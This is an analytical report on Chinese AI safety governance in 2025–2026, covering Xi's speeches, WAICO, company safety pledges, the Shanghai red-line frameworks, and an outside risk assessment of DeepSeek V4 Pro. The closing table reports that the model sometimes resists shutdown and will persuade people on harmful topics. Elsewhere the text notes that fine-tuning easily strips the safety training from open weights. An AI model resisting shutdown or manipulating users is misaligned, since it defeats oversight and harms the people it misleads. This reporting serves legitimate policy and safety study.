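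The *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), delivered at the next Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, made four proposals, on openness, security, cultural diversity and global governance. On security, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Chinese planners had called for the same systems at home in 2025. The Initiative had made human control a task for "R&D entities", whereas Xi said countries should secure it through law and supervision. Human control also carried more weight in a leader's speech than as the fifth of the Initiative's eleven recommendations.

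| | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | Xi's speech, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development and security | "Equal emphasis" | Separate points, mostly on development | "Shared prosperity and common security" |
| Human control | A task for developers | "Controllability" only | A task for states |
| Managing risk | Tests based on risk levels | Adds information sharing and emergency response | Laws, monitoring, warning, emergency response |
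| Foreign restrictions | Opposes exclusive groups and coercive measures | Asks for fewer technology barriers | Opposes "overstretching" national security |
| Institution | Discussion of a UN body to govern AI | Support for the UN's new AI panel and dialogue | WAICO, alongside the UN |

Straight after the passage on human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. Xi's own security concept covers twenty fields, including AI, so his request makes more sense as an objection to American chip controls. The doctrine allows a broad idea of security in domestic policy, but Chinese diplomats object when another government uses a similarly broad idea to restrict China.

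Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years, AI application centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. All three promises spread the use of AI. On the same day, the NDRC and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on data, computing power, open source and applications, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). But the conference also produced an action plan on ethical governance, which the city lists among the main results in *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

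### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will be headquartered. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists eight more that joined soon afterwards. The 37 members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Iran and Vietnam. The only European members apart from Russia are Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. The United States, India and the countries of the European Union are not on the list, so China is the only member whose companies train models near the frontier.

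China's legislature ratified the organisation's founding agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) lists 38 founding members and describes China as the first to approve the agreement. It takes effect after three ratifications, so it still needed two more.

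The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, according to an article-by-article review by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. WAICO's functions are to match members' needs with suppliers, build members' AI capacity, coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage open-source development, and work with the UN and other organisations. One of its four purposes is to address AI risks together, but none of its functions is to inspect companies, test models, set capability thresholds or stop releases.

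A Council of all the members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council aims for consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 29 members, a meeting of 20 would have a quorum, and 14 votes could be enough to pass a decision. The Council can accept money from companies as long as this does not distort the organisation's purposes. A member can leave with a year's notice.

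Magliveras suggests that WAICO could still matter legally, because it might produce binding principles without a new treaty, and the UN might then find them hard to ignore. The voting rules make this conceivable, but WAICO's promoters have described something much less demanding. Xinhua's Chinese service reported after the signing that membership will not bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" (不必要的约束和限制) on a country's AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves some room for rules, but the assurance is better suited to recruiting governments that want more AI than to introducing a regulator.

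On the German international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, a legal scholar discussed China's 2025 proposal and outlined a stronger WAICO that could harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. China's own Initiative had supported discussion of a UN institution "to govern AI". But WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), and its name refers to cooperation rather than governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His description fits the Initiative's support for equal access better than its support for discussing a UN institution.

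*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, presents differing expert views on what WAICO is for. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 thinks China can use it to normalise its state-centred approach, so that members then promote that approach in more influential forums. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS doubts that WAICO is mainly about norms. In her view, it treats AI safety as a matter of giving capabilities to states that lack them, and so far it mostly brings together activities that China was already running with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through cheap open models than through documents.

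If Blablová is right, the safety of those models matters more than WAICO's formal documents. She cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, and hopes that WAICO might encourage better testing. But WAICO's main promise also makes caution harder, because a Chinese company that withheld the weights of a dangerous model would be withholding something its government has told dozens of countries they have an equal right to use. Officials could defend the decision on security grounds, and the draft export controls of October show that they are willing to keep some technology in China. They would still have to explain to WAICO's members how this differed from an American restriction.

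### The proposal to pace frontier AI

On the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026, Xi proposed an initiative on open-source AI at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi. In the United States, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development of frontier AI.

On September 14, 2026, Reuters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the Americans. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, 2026).

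Bloomberg asked for more detail the next day, and also how China assessed the risk that AI could help produce biological weapons. Guo was much less dismissive this time, and accepted a good part of the worry behind Amodei's proposal, which the ministry had rejected. He said the speed of AI made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*, 2026). He also repeated that China gives development and security equal emphasis, and pointed to version 3.0 of TC260's framework, released the day before.

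The Chinese argument against the proposal is based largely on the terms Amodei set. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, Amodei wanted worldwide pacing with China's cooperation, but he also wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and to continue export controls on advanced chips. If companies in both countries slow down equally, the American lead remains. If Washington also keeps restricting chips, both measures slow Chinese companies and the lead may grow. Some analysts already regard the chip controls as pacing that only China has to accept. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia says that Beijing sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and won't endanger it after spending years narrowing the gap.

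This is a good argument against Amodei's version of a slowdown, but it doesn't apply to every kind. A limit on the speed of progress tends to preserve the American lead, while a ceiling on ability could close it. If both countries agreed not to train models above a certain level until they had better safeguards, the leading American companies would reach that level first, and Chinese companies could keep catching up until they reached it too. Officials who worried only about the American lead would therefore have some reason to discuss a ceiling, provided there was a way to check that both sides obeyed it. Those who accepted the 2025 white paper's position that failing to develop is itself a danger would still be reluctant.

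The events of September can't show which kind of official decides China's policy, because nobody with authority over American policy offered a ceiling. Amodei runs a company, and Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" that same month. Chinese leaders have themselves warned about the race. According to MIRI, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" was a gray rhino, meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI reads such statements as signs of a desire to coordinate. It selected them to support that conclusion, and they are easy to make, but they count against the idea that Beijing considers all talk of restraint an American trick. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher, told the Guardian that he also saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume.

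### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after Xi's visit to Washington later in September. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, Lim (2026) interprets China's aim as an equal seat where countries set AI standards. A dialogue between two governments fits that aim much better than a plan from an American company.

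Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. None of the written statements after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

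One criticism of such language is that it commits nobody to anything. A government can only break a promise of human control if the promise specifies which systems it covers and what control means. Control could mean that a person approves every important action, that someone can switch the system off, or only that a company is legally responsible for it. A developer could meet the last definition with a model that nobody can stop. The promise would also have to set a limit at which work stops and give the other side a way to check. The public accounts of the talks contain none of these details, so companies in both countries could continue as before.

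A narrow promise can be more useful than a broad one, even without inspections. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. They set up no means of verification, but officials in either country can tell what the promise forbids. It is much harder to tell what would violate the broader promise to keep AI "always under human control."

The incident channel may prove more valuable, because two governments can warn each other about an escaped agent without first agreeing on how to control AI. But a government has to know about an incident before it can give a warning, and Beijing might learn of one late because Chinese law does not require developers to tell regulators what an unreleased model can do. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment thought in September that neither government seemed prepared for a real loss-of-control incident.

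The autumn's events fit the doctrine well, since Beijing accepted only measures against risk that did not slow development. But Washington, which has no such doctrine, also chose to talk without slowing development.

### How the diplomacy returns to Chinese standards

The CAC soon began using the Initiative domestically. In early November 2023, about two weeks after Xi announced it, TC260 held a week of meetings on standards. At the meetings, Gao Lin, then head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, proposed using the Initiative as a guiding framework for developing standards, according to SESEC. In September 2024, TC260 presented the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework as a way to implement the Initiative.

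Several of the Initiative's ideas reappear in the framework, sometimes in more detail. The call for tests based on risk levels became a grading scheme in 2025, and the complaint about technological monopolies became one of the framework's listed risks. The overlap is clearest on human control. Two months after Xi's Shanghai speech, TC260 put the same four measures into its principle on loss of control, this time for Chinese ministries and developers.

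The vague language about human control has some practical use. A Chinese engineer who wants money for shutdown tests can now cite Xi, an initiative China sent to the UN and a national framework. These are probably more persuasive inside a company than a foreign research paper. The company can cite the same texts to show regulators its loyalty and foreign customers its concern for safety. But TC260 has not specified a test for human control, so the company could choose one that its model already passes.

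## The safety commitments Chinese companies have signed

Chinese AI companies have made safety promises in two documents. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international pledge that the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Those three and fourteen other companies signed a domestic pledge in December 2024. The domestic pledge overlaps so much with the Seoul one that it was probably based on it. But it omits the most demanding part, a promise to set limits on risk in advance and to withhold a model that exceeds them.

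### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul text has eight numbered commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces them in full in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies agree to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. If a model reaches a threshold, they may continue only if safeguards would keep the remaining risk below it. In extreme cases, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all.

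Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The companies choose their own thresholds, so a lenient company could pick one that no foreseeable model would reach. They can also change their approach if they publicly explain why. But the signatories accept that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so a published threshold gives outsiders something definite to check.

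Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, and thinks their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records no later additions.

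AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had fulfilled their Seoul commitments by the second half of 2025, but it also calls compliance patchy worldwide. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI companies' safety frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative thresholds, and outsiders have done little to assess whether companies follow their frameworks.

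### The AIIA pledge of December 2024

The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) announced its own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the first 17 signatories. They include the model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, and the large technology companies Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business). The others are iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is the most obvious company missing from the list.

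In the preamble, the signatories say they want to seize a new round of development opportunities and will use high-level safety and security to support high-quality development. This closely follows the 2025 white paper's line on high-standard security and high-quality development. The pledge presents security as a means to development. The companies do not say that the two have equal weight, or what they would do if a safety measure meant giving up a product.

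The slogan fits the second of the six numbered commitments well, though none of them repeats it. In the second, companies promise tests that will improve their models' "performance, safety, and reliability", with particular attention to industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, all fields where the government wants businesses to adopt AI. Such tests protect patients and also help sales, because a hospital will not buy a model that invents dosages.

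| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Throughout a model's life, with a focus on severe risks | Throughout a model's life, with no particular risks named |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | By specialists, before each release or update |
| Thresholds | Levels of intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines |
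| Promise not to deploy | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | None |
| Security of weights | Protection of unreleased weights, including from insiders | Weights not mentioned; penetration tests of infrastructure |
| Data | No separate commitment | Checks for poisoned data; encryption and access controls |
| Open models | No separate commitment | "Appropriate" safety measures |
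| Transparency | A published safety framework; more detail for governments | Disclosure of safety practices, abilities, limits and risks |
| Governance | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | A named leader and a specialist team |

The Chinese text is at least as good as the Seoul one on several points. Its commitment to a named safety leader is easier to check than Seoul's commitment to "sufficient resources". Singer finds its requirements for data and infrastructure more comprehensive than Seoul's, and its clause on open-source releases covers a practice in which Chinese companies are especially competitive. The promise to manage risk throughout development also goes further than China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which exempt a model until the public can use it.

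The AIIA commitments have no real counterpart to the Seoul text's thresholds, promise not to deploy, protection of weights, or role for outsiders. Seoul signatories commit to external red-teaming and to explaining how governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models. AIIA signatories accept the "oversight of all stakeholders" in the preamble, but do not promise to let any of them test a model.

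The "risk baselines" come closest to a threshold. They are "realistic" in the official English and 符合实际需求 ("suited to actual needs") in the Chinese text published in 2025. Under either wording, a company sets its own baseline and does not say what will happen if a model falls short of it. Infrastructure security also gives model weights some protection, since good penetration testing makes them harder to steal.

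The omissions matter most when a company wants to release a dangerous model. Suppose testers find that a model can break into computer systems with little human help, and that no available safeguard reliably prevents this. A company that had signed only the AIIA pledge could disclose the problem in the model's documentation, adopt whatever measures it considered appropriate, and publish the weights without breaking the pledge. Under the Seoul commitments, the company would first have had to say how much hacking ability was too much, and releasing a model that exceeded that level would break a public promise.

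### Why the Chinese pledge has no red lines

Singer suggests that the AIIA left out red lines because the government wanted AI to boost the economy. After the crackdown on technology companies in the early 2020s, officials were worried about appearing to overregulate again. The timing fits this explanation, because the AIIA published the pledge while the government was still trying to catch up with American AI.

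The list of signatories suggests a simpler reason. The AIIA wanted one text for 17 companies, including a chatbot start-up, a face-recognition company and a telephone operator. Most had no model that could plausibly help someone make a pathogen and would have struggled to write a threshold for that risk, but commitments to data security and safety teams apply to all of them.

Party doctrine probably did not forbid red lines. Three of the companies signed the Seoul text, which includes thresholds and a promise not to deploy, two of them after the AIIA pledge came out. CAICT, the AIIA's secretariat, also referred signatories to foreign frameworks when it asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and evaluation datasets, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the request referred to OpenAI's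 Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both of which tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability.

According to Singer, a Chinese institution typically first launches a domestic version of an international idea in the party's language, which makes the idea legitimate at home. China then moves closer to the international version. For example, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before China signed the declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain. MiniMax and 01.AI fit this pattern by signing the AIIA pledge and then the Seoul one, but the other companies on the AIIA's list have not followed them.

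### The 2025 revision

On 26 July 2025, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, and representatives of several other institutions released a revised text of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. This text, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), is from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions founded that February. It is in Chinese and English, and often translates 安全 as "security and safety".

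The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth, on frontier research, now includes a promise to assess how people could abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent such abuse in "high-risk scenarios", which the drafters did not specify. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Yu warned at the same session that people could misuse advanced AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so he at least seems to have been thinking of catastrophes. The new seventh commitment uses the language of China's AI diplomacy and covers international exchanges on safety, public education and help in closing the "intelligence divide".

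The 2025 text also drops the signatories' 2024 promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, the only passage in the pledge that came close to addressing loss of control. The drafters may simply have wanted a shorter clause that would not go out of date. Still, the companies' promises became more explicit about misuse and less explicit about control in the same summer that Premier Li Qiang told the conference that humans should always control AI.

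Five companies had joined the original 17 by then: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models. CAICT and the AIIA also opened a website with summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI found these fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies' practices. The summaries cover the purpose of a safety team, for example, but not whether DeepSeek's team had ever delayed a model. Some companies have disclosed more in their own technical reports and system cards.

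### Did DeepSeek refuse to sign again?

AI Frontiers describes the 2025 text as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. If that is right, DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, declined to renew its promise just as the promise began to cover frontier misuse. The opposing account is that the 2025 document was the AIIA's plan for future work, not a second round, so companies had nothing to sign yet. On this account, DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first pledge.

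The document is more than a work plan, because it repeats most of the 2024 pledge and calls the commitments "our code of conduct". But it is an unusual company pledge, because the members of CnAISDA, who make the promises, are universities, laboratories and think tanks. It also has no list of signatories. In the accompanying announcement, CAICT said it would work with the "signing enterprises" (签署企业) on disclosure and testing, but did not say which text they had signed.

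Accounts of the five new companies differ in the same way. Concordia AI describes them as joining the original 17, which implies a single list of signatories even though the pledge's wording had changed. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, say that the five signed the updated commitments. Most likely, CAICT amended the pledge and kept the original companies on the list without having them sign again. If so, DeepSeek's absence is very weak evidence of its attitude to safety.

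It is still unclear whether the first 17 companies accept the new wording. DeepSeek, for example, has promised to red-team its models before release, but it may not have promised to prevent their misuse in high-risk scenarios. The AIIA could settle this by publishing a dated list of signatories for the 2025 text.

The pledge seems not to have been revised again in 2026. In February, China Daily reported that the new international safety report still put the number of companies in the AIIA's pledge at 17. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered both earlier versions, but its headlines from May to October mention no new one. They do mention ByteDance's new safety department and draft AI laws by Chinese experts.

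### Yellow lines and red lines

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which no company wrote, contains the thresholds missing from the companies' pledge. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published it in July 2025 and released a second version in July 2026. They intend it to guide developers of general-purpose models.

It grew out of what the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, calls the "45-degree law". This holds that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that progress follows the diagonal on a graph of the two. The idea is close to an engineering version of giving development and security equal weight, and an NDRC official praised it at the 2025 conference as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which develops the idea, adds a "yellow line" to give early warning before a model reaches a "red line", and presents this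 as a complement to foreign schemes such as Anthropic's.

A red line is an outcome that the developer must not allow. A yellow line is a test result suggesting that a model is close to crossing a red line. In the framework, the two lines divide models into three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model with ordinary precautions, but a yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and specific authorisation. If a model enters the red zone, the developer should restrict its release or further development.

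For biological risks, one red line in the 2025 version is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", as Zhang and colleagues report. A developer cannot test for that outcome directly, so it runs benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, which asks multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical tasks in biological research. A high score puts the model over the yellow line. In the 2026 version, the developer can then check customers' identities, filter their prompts and the model's answers, and monitor where they deploy it. It also has to judge whether the model has crossed the red line by considering who might use it, under what conditions, and what it would enable them to do.

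The yellow line is much easier to apply than the red one, because a benchmark score doesn't show whether an untrained person could really grow and spread a pathogen with a model's help. A developer that wants to release a model could therefore accept that it is in the yellow zone and argue indefinitely that it is not in the red. A benchmark can also overstate the risk, since a model that knows a lot of biology may be of little help to a novice in a laboratory.

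The laboratory applied the first version of the framework to 18 leading models, Chinese and foreign. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow lines for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The framework would have required extra safeguards for those models, but the laboratory has no authority to make developers add them.

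### Z.AI and the version for open weights

Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.AI abroad, is the company with the clearest connection to the framework. In November 2026, Zhipu and Concordia AI published a companion for open models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the problem that the main framework's yellow-zone safeguards stop working when a developer publishes the weights. Z.AI can check the identity of someone who uses its API, but not of someone who downloads the weights. The downloaded model keeps its safety training, but an attacker can undo it with a small number of harmful training examples.

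| Zone | Main framework | Open-weight version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights, if even altered copies would pose acceptable risk |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and authorisation | Release in stages, limit access to vetted users, or offer only an API for now |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend release until a new evaluation |

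Tse and colleagues therefore set a lower limit on dangerous abilities for open models. A developer should test the most dangerous version that a skilled attacker could make from the weights, so an ability that is tolerable behind an API may be too dangerous to publish. Their example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Selected security partners evaluated it first, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

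The document is much closer to the Seoul commitments than the AIIA pledge is, because it includes a point at which a developer should not release a model. But it is weaker than the Seoul commitments in two ways. First, it is guidance for developers in general, so Z.AI has not promised to follow it with its next model. Second, its thresholds are hard to check. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" that includes how well society could withstand the harm, so the same model could be above the threshold one year and below it the next. This is sensible in principle, since better screening of DNA orders makes a biology model less dangerous. But an outsider would find it hard to show that a developer had judged wrongly, and the Seoul signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

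The amount of testing they recommend also depends on how an open model compares with closed ones. A model that surpasses the best closed systems needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light checks. They reason that a weaker model adds little to what attackers can already get elsewhere. This favours companies that trail the leaders, as Chinese developers of open models usually have. The argument is less convincing where the closed model has working safeguards and the open one does not, because attackers may be getting that ability in usable form for the first time. Tse and colleagues recognise a related problem, that each release in a series can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

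They also exclude loss of control from their risk analysis because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That may be true of a single copy, but they also point out that a developer cannot recall a published model or make users install a fix. This would matter a great deal if the fault were a tendency to evade oversight.

### CnAISDA and the state

Eight founding members launched CnAISDA at the Paris summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

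 Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety first.

CnAISDA's founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai and Beijing AI laboratories, CAICT, and CCID, another research body under the industry ministry. Its best-known figures are Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, conclude that its main job is to represent China abroad. CnAISDA leaves the testing of frontier models to its members, whereas the British and American institutes do it themselves. In an article after the 2025 conference, the same three researchers added that it had no staff or budget of its own. It still organises meetings, including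 one in Shanghai in July 2026 that is described in Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

Singer and colleagues think the government supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants a place in international discussions, although several of the network's experts seem sincerely worried about catastrophic risks. They were puzzled that the network includes CCID, which has done little work on AI safety, and suggest that it may be there to represent industrial development. If so, the network's membership reflects the balance between development and security.

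The bodies behind the commitments differ in how close they are to the state:

| Body | Role | Connection to the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIIA | Organises the company pledge | Industry alliance under the industry ministry's guidance |
| CAICT | Runs the AIIA's secretariat and follows up the pledge | Belongs to the industry ministry |
| CnAISDA | Issued the 2025 text | An NDRC official confirmed government support; formal status unclear |
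| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Co-wrote the yellow and red lines | State-backed laboratory |
| Concordia AI | Co-wrote both risk frameworks | Independent social enterprise |

The AIIA pledge is legally voluntary, but the organisation that asks companies how they are keeping it belongs to the ministry that oversees their industry. Companies therefore have a reason to answer that the Seoul signatories lack, though little reason to answer in detail, as the 43 generic practices show. Moonshot has become a leading developer without signing the pledge.

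The connection may matter more for future regulation. AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer reports that these became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If regulators used the 2024 pledge in the same way, they could readily require safety teams, red-teaming and disclosure, but they would need another source for thresholds. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require every frontier developer to test for catastrophic risks and publish a safety policy, and argue that this would fit the prevention and monitoring stages of China's existing system for emergencies. Regulators could start from a Chinese text, the Shanghai framework, but they would have to turn its red lines into requirements an inspector could check.

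## What Chinese developers test, publish and withhold

Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety results for their models. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found a published safety result for only 31 of them (3.6%). China Economic Review relayed Reuters' report of the finding in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). In autumn 2026, five of the nine companies took further steps, from commissioning an outside test to keeping a model's weights private.

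### What SemiAnalysis counted

The nine companies are Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.AI (Zhipu). A release counted if the researchers could match a published safety result to that specific model. As reported, the definition doesn't require a test for dangerous capabilities, so a score for refusing harmful requests could qualify. Nine releases, or 1.1%, had a result published by launch day. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases, which leaves 13 with some disclosure but no result for the specific model.

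*The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026), overstates what the 3.6% figure means by describing it as the share of releases that came with a published safety report. Of the 31 results, 22 appeared after launch, and a single test score is much less than a report.

In other ways the figure may make the companies look worse than they are. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that they could have run tests without publishing them. Any company that files a public chatbot in China has to run the content tests in the national standard, but the results go to regulators. The sample also averages about 95 releases per company, so it must include many small or specialised models that nobody would expect to be dangerous. If all 31 results were for flagship models, the disclosure rate for those models would be much higher than 3.6%. The count also starts in 2021, more than three years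 before the AIIA pledge, so the overall figure cannot show whether disclosure improved after companies signed. It also cannot be used to compare them with American developers, whom SemiAnalysis did not include.

The launch-day figure is harder to excuse, because a safety result is most useful before people start relying on a model or downloading its weights. In more than five years, the nine companies provided one by launch day for nine releases.

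### Five cases from autumn 2026

Thorbecke argues that Chinese practice is changing, and gives five examples. The examples differ most in whether testing happened early enough to affect the release.

| Developer and model | What the company did | Who did the testing | Could a bad result have stopped the release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent, Hy4 | Limited hacking data in training; published a system card | Third parties, for part of the card | Perhaps the weights, but not the hosted model |
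| DeepSeek, V4 Pro 0813 | Commissioned an outside assessment | Concordia AI | No, the report came about 15 weeks later |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced the model's hacking ability | Moonshot | Yes, and the company changed the model |
| Zhipu, GLM-5.3 | Released the weights in stages | Zhipu and selected security partners | Yes, for the weights |
| Alibaba, latest flagship | Added guardrails; kept a stronger version closed | No tester named | Unclear |

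### Tencent's system card

Tencent's 81-page system card for Hy4, its latest large model, includes independent evaluations of frontier risks. Thorbecke reports that Tencent is the first major Chinese AI company to publish such a card. These evaluations go beyond the AIIA pledge that Tencent had signed, which does not require companies to let outsiders test their models.

The system card for Hy4 came too late to protect the model's first users. When Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November, it said the weights and system cards would follow "in the coming days". *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the model was already running in Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot, office assistant and cloud service, and was available through outside platforms such as OpenRouter. A bad safety result could still have delayed the weights, but Tencent had already put a 770-billion-parameter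 preview of Hy4 on the download site Hugging Face on 28 August, according to The News International's *Tencent's Hy4 AI model beats rivals in coding tests* (2026). By SemiAnalysis's stricter measure, Hy4 would not count as a model with safety results at launch.

A card published at release also appears after the company has already used the model itself. According to Dotson, Tencent used Hy4 with an autonomous research agent called Hyra 2.0 to improve the infrastructure for training smaller models. Tencent presented this as a stage of "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI helps to improve AI. Speeding up the training of small models falls far short of a model redesigning itself, but TC260 had called for vigilance about self-improving models less than two months earlier. China's rules on generative AI exempt such internal work. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, says that keeping recursive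 self-improvement safe will require international cooperation.

### DeepSeek's commissioned assessment

DeepSeek paid for an assessment by Concordia AI, the social enterprise that co-wrote two Chinese frameworks for frontier risk. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These are good terms for a paid evaluation, but Concordia has some ties to the industry. It wrote its framework for open models with Zhipu, whose GLM-5.3 is one of the models in the comparison.

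Thorbecke describes the assessment as a test of whether V4 Pro could escape human control, but it was broader. Concordia tested five kinds of risk:

| Area | Main finding |
| --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit software flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Exceeds human baselines on some benchmarks; may help with laboratory problems and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
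| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but less than the strongest models tested |
| Manipulation | Easier to spot than its predecessor; more willing than other models to persuade people on harmful topics |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long; sometimes resists shutdown |

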